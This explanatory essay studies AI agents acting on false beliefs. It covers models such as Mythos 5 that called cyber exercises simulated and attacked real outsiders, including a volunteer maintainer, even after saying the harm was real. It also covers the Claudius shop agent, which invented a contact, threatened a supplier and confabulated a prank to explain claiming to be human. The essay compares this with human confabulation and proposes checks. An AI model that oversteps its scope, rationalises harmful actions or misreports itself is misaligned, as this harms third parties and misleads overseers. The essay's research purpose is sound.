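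Anthropic also used a method that describes the model's activations in words, and found signs of "this is real" in 44 of 234 actions (19%) where the written reasoning called the surroundings simulated. Another tool measured how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. The sentences about the simulation contained no hedging, but the tool found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in them, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

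Repeated descriptions of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing", accompanied 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. They also accompanied 10 of the 210 answers in which the internal model said it would not act against real targets and then carried on.

All of this has innocent explanations. The descriptions can be made up. A model that is arguing that its surroundings are simulated, and is about to continue its task, is literally building a justification for continuing. "Real" may sometimes mean only that a web page had loaded properly. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and gives them less weight than the model's reasoning and its answers to questions. The evidence fits an unsure model that overstated its confidence in writing at least as well as it fits a model that knew the truth and hid it.

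### A mixed picture in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved.

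AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so the agents had less reason to think that everything they reached was simulated. But AISI could not say when they understood that their actions were real, and described its early analysis as "a mixed picture". In the most serious case, Mythos 5 targeted a volunteer who maintains an open-source project, and referred to the people involved as "personas".

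An agent can accept that its connection is real and still believe that the people it deals with are not. Anthropic saw this in later simulated tests. In 24% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it accepted that the network was real but took the people on it for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while saying that both were real. An agent that gives up part of a false belief in response to evidence can still take the same action because of the part it keeps.

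Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the case for AISI. They took the summary produced by a compaction just before the harmful act, added statements that the maintainer and the internet were real, and let the model continue from there with simulated tool results. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. It nevertheless continued in every sample, even with 16 added statements. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

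Six of the seven models compared often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the six, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. For these models, a correct answer to a direct question was poor evidence that the agent had corrected the belief it was acting on.

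Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the reasons models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence for either view. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model, including less capable ones, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

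The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of completing the task. The one-sidedness supports this reading, since random mistakes should sometimes favour the other conclusion. But the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and bad arguments are easier to spot when their conclusion is false. They also had little information about how the models were trained, and describe their evidence about causes as indirect.

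METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR released in October, is separate from that investigation and is based only on a report Anthropic wrote in August.

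### Newer models and the effect of training

Anthropic's newer models did better in most tests, but not all. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 transcript from the moment of commitment, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. On the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, and it stopped in none of the replays that started from the point where the internal model had recognised a real company. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of those replays.

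In new simulated exercises that the models could not solve within the rules, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying they were in a simulation. In these tests they were right, which makes the results hard to interpret.

Models can also mistake a simulation for the real internet. In AISI's simulated exercises, software made up all the tool results, but every model except OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said more often that the internet services it reached were real than that they were simulated. In one run, Mythos 5 examined a made-up security certificate, reasoned that no practice network could have it, and concluded that it was talking to the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and attacked outsiders in 32%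 of them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated, because some models also say this in ordinary use.

It is unclear why the newer models improved. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic credits changes in training. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not have become better at telling when its actions are real.

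Training may also have encouraged the false belief. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes "this is simulated" during training is usually right. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a simulation to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour, mostly on tasks with mock websites where a fault blocked the intended solution. This behaviour became less common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training directly rewarded it. Anthropic has found no single root cause.

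Training a model to accept failure seems to help. Anthropic had built some training tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately and reward a model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. To measure their effect, it took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a broader set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with the extra tasks 2.8. The comparison used 12 simulated scenarios, and it suggests that a model can get better at weighing evidence about its situation when it has learned that it is allowed to fail.

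## Repairs that rest on an invented explanation

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents held on to a false belief about their situation. An agent that ran a small shop in 2025 gave up its false belief and went back to work, but its explanation for the mistake was untrue.

### The shopkeeper that took itself for a person

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

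In June 2025, Anthropic published this account of what happened that spring:

1. On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed.
2. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service.
3. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. It then began to act as if it were human.
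4. On the morning of 1 April, it said it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.
5. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.
6. It noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with security, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. No such meeting took place.
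7. It gave employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

Claudius came to accept, correctly, that it was a language model, but it also believed, falsely, that someone had modified it for a joke.

In effect, the employees attempted an outside reset by telling Claudius the truth. But they did not explain why it had claimed to be a person, and those claims were still in its record. Claudius could have explained the claims by concluding that it sometimes makes things up, but that would have cast doubt on everything else it had written. The story that someone had altered it as a joke explained them without doing so. This may be why the story worked, but that is a guess. Anthropic does not know what set off the confusion or how Claudius got out of it. It notes that parts of the set-up really were deceptive. For example, Claudius was using Slack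 when its instructions described email.

The model may instead have noticed the date and been playing a part all along, in which case it had no false belief to correct. Anthropic says that no part of the episode was a joke, and the trouble with Sarah began the day before. But Anthropic doesn't report any test that would rule out role-play.

Anthropic's December update, *Project Vend* (2025), mentions the identity crisis in one line without explaining it. By then Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had better tools. It also had to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business did better, and the update describes no similar episode. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell which change, if any, removed the cause.

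Claudius could still be badly wrong about its own workplace. Staff persuaded it, without evidence, that one of them had won an election to be the shop's chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. The overseers had already chosen another AI agent for the job, but that agent was not much use as a check on Claudius because it ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

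### Confabulation in people

Claudius's story about the meeting looks like confabulation, which researchers have studied in people for decades. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that confabulating patients believe what they say, so they are not lying.

Some of the clearest cases of invented explanations come from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half then receives information that the other lacks, and usually only the left half can speak. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a test of one such patient. Researchers showed a bird's foot to the left half of the patient's brain and a snowstorm to the right half. Asked to choose matching pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken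 with the right hand, which the left half controls, and to a shovel with the left hand. When the researchers asked about the shovel, the patient, speaking from the left half, which had not seen the snowstorm, said it was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

*A little history goes a long way* describes a similar case. A patient stood up because the right half of his brain had read the words "stand up". He explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

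Gazzaniga calls this tendency of the left half of the brain to explain things "the interpreter", and it can make people less accurate. In one task, people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order. People look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time, the score they would get by guessing "top" on a random 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). They would be right 80% of the time if they always guessed "top", as the right half of the brain does.

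People with intact brains also give false reasons for what they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, describe two surveys in which passers-by judged the quality of clothes laid out in a row. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to prefer whatever was furthest to the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

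An older experiment shows how easily people can credit a false cause instead of the true one. In 1931, the psychologist Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. People who were stuck usually found it within 45 seconds of seeing Maier casually set a cord swinging, but fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of these people credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

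Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of themselves resemble outsiders' guesses. They had 152 students read an extract from a novel, with or without certain passages. The passages made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Students who had read the passages said the passages had increased the impact, and students who had not read them predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the first group may have been guessing too. Claudius's account of itself was also one that any outsider might have thought of on 1 April.

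A survey of this kind can reveal false reasons only across a group, since any one shopper may really have liked the weave. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify them in individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such rounds (13%), and in no more than 26% even counting those who said so later. When they missed the swap, the reasons they gave were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected face had.

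Researchers disagree about how many of these people were really fooled. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out reluctance to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found a good deal of reluctance in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which used a computer version with photographs of varied subjects. Their 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards picked out 84% of them, with few false alarms. Ten never objected during the experiment, and nine of these said they had thought the swaps were part of it. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the wrong picture anyway. Participants' pupils also widened after swaps they did not report.

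In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants missed more, failing to report about a quarter of the swaps either at the time or later. Both experiments used no sleight of hand and eight swaps per person instead of three, so they don't show that Johansson's participants noticed as much. But they show that someone can give a fluent reason for a choice without believing that they made it. Likewise, if Claudius was only playing along, its story was not confabulation.

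Denial of paralysis is closer to Mythos 5's case, because the false belief is about the person's own abilities. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people who can't move their left arm or leg insist that they can. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports that when they try and fail, they may claim to have moved. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, report the condition in about 20–30% of patients with right-hemisphere strokes. As with Mythos 5, motivation may play a part. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, notes that Joseph Babinski, who named the condition, already wondered whether some patients were protecting themselves from the truth.

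Some of these patients recover by looking at evidence. One regained awareness immediately and permanently after watching a video of their own attempt to move. Kim and colleagues think this works because the patient sees the arm from outside and after the event, so the faulty monitoring of their own movements no longer interferes. In another patient, video had a dramatic effect at first, but the denial came back. Stimulating the balance organs of the inner ear can also restore awareness, usually briefly, without giving the patient any evidence about the arm. The review covers only nine studies, the largest with eight patients.

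### Explanations that models make up

When a language model explains an earlier answer, it produces new text that may not draw on whatever caused that answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that the model could instead build a plausible story from the answer alone. We can't tell from a transcript which has happened. If an explanation leaves out a known cause, the model may have ignored that cause while explaining, or used it without naming it.

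*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a case where models had no past choice to remember. The experimenters showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. All runs were identical up to that point, so no run could contain a choice of its own, and the models' later answers were spread across the ten options. When asked for reasons, the models gave explanations that fitted whichever option they had named. When the context already contained a secret choice, however, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and if the context also contained a reason, the model reported that reason. Models can therefore report a past choice faithfully when there is a record of it, but, dangerously, they also answer when there is no record.

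Models also leave out causes that did affect their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint in a question while demonstrably using one. The omissions may be selective. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the same holds for mistakes about a model's own situation, its account of how it corrected a mistake may be even less reliable than its account of how it made it.

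A convincing confession is not much better evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* asked six models to guess the age of a text's author, then told them the truth and recorded their explanations. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used a form of "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, for instance to admit that it had taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth, yet the stereotype influenced its judgements more than any other model's.

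*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded somewhat more often, so they were better at identifying what their decisions depended on. But a prompt that guided models with a rationale made their edits more like a human's and less faithful to their own decisions, so an explanation can become more persuasive while becoming less accurate.

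### Is a confabulated repair good enough?

The practical case for accepting a repair that rests on an invented explanation is that the agent works again. Claudius went back to selling snacks, and it now correctly believed it was software, which was the belief that mattered most for its job. An agent that knows this won't promise to turn up in person wearing a blazer. A flawed explanation can still help. In the Reflexion experiments, an agent found its lamp using a lesson that was partly wrong. Anthropic couldn't find a correct explanation for Claudius's behavior either, so if Claudius had needed one before it could resume work, the shop might have stayed shut.

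A true belief held for a bad reason is often as useful as knowledge for a while. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right will catch their train. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will guide others there as well as a man who knows the way. He adds that people don't keep correct opinions for long unless they work out why those opinions are true.

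Claudius's belief that it was a language model may have rested on the invented meeting. In a truth maintenance system, that belief would lose its support as soon as someone proved that the meeting never happened, unless the agent had also recorded better reasons. The employees had given Claudius some better reasons, but we don't know whether it was relying on them.

The invented cause also replaced the real one. If the confusion came from working for weeks on a growing pile of notes, for example, it could happen again on any day, and on most days the agent could not blame an April Fool's joke. An agent that thinks a colleague altered it has no reason to check its own notes for other inventions, including Sarah.

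The false memory could itself cause harm. According to Claudius's notes, people at Anthropic had secretly changed what it believed. An agent that relies on such an entry might blame its next mistake on another prank, or distrust an employee who is telling it the truth. The employees who heard the story were baffled, but a new manager who had only the notes might have believed the story and started looking for whoever had tampered with the agent.

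This matters little for an agent whose context ends that evening. But Claudius was meant to keep running and to depend on its notes, so the repair, though better than none, was not good enough. A developer could keep the benefit by replacing the entry about the meeting with a true record that Claudius claimed to be a person, that it is a language model, and that nobody knows why it got confused. The grid experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues give this some support, because agents did better with a truthful note about an error and worse with a record rewritten to hide it. The new entry would be an outside correction, but it would correct only the agent's record of its past.

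### Telling a recovery from a confabulated repair

The simplest check is whether the evidence the agent cites exists. Claudius fails because it cited a meeting that never happened. This check requires only a reliable log that the agent did not write. An agent can pass and still give a false explanation, because the evidence it cites may be real but have played no part in its change of mind. Maier's participants, for example, had seen him twirl the weight, but that was not what led them to the solution.

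Researchers can check whether a piece of evidence caused a repair by rerunning the agent without it. With Claudius, they could separately vary the employees' objections, the date, and the note about the meeting. If it returned to normal in 90 of 100 reruns dated 1 April but only 20 of 100 dated 8 April, the date would have caused most of the change, although it has no bearing on whether a language model is a person. If Claudius instead recovered much less often without the objections, it would look more like an agent that had responded to good reasons and then falsely explained why it changed.

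Nobody can run this test without a saved copy of Claudius's context, and Anthropic reports no reruns. Anthropic did run a similar test on the research model that stopped attacking a real company in 2026. When the company's name looked fictitious, the model never stopped. If Claudius stayed confused whenever the note about the meeting was missing, its correction would depend on the note, but the note would still be false. Removing one good reason may also change nothing, because the agent may have another that is enough by itself.

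Another check is to ask several separate copies of the agent what happened and compare their answers. The question should be neutral, such as "What do you remember about 31 March?", because "Who played the joke on you?" assumes there was a joke. If the copies gave different causes, the agent probably improvised its account. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because all the copies would read the same note about the meeting, and the experiment on secret choices suggests that they would repeat it faithfully. The questions would have to go to copies without the note, and Anthropic doesn't report asking any. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model's description of itself means something only if it predicts what the model does in other contexts. By that standard, if a prank caused the confusion, Claudius should not get confused in the same way when nobody has modified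 it.

Finally, an agent that has recovered should revise what it built on the false belief. People do not always do this. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, studied 26 stroke patients, 11 of whom denied their paralysis. The patients estimated how well they could do everyday two-handed tasks, tried them, judged how the attempt had gone, and then estimated their ability again. Among those in denial, poor attention to one side of space seemed to affect how much a failed attempt changed what they expected to manage later, but not whether they noticed the failure.

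This last test can be applied to Claudius only in part. Claudius passes to the extent that it stopped claiming to be a person and resumed its normal work. But it had also made up a colleague named Sarah and a contract signing, promised to make deliveries in person wearing a blue blazer, and tried to alert security. Anthropic does not say whether Claudius removed Sarah from its notes or told customers that it would not be making those deliveries.
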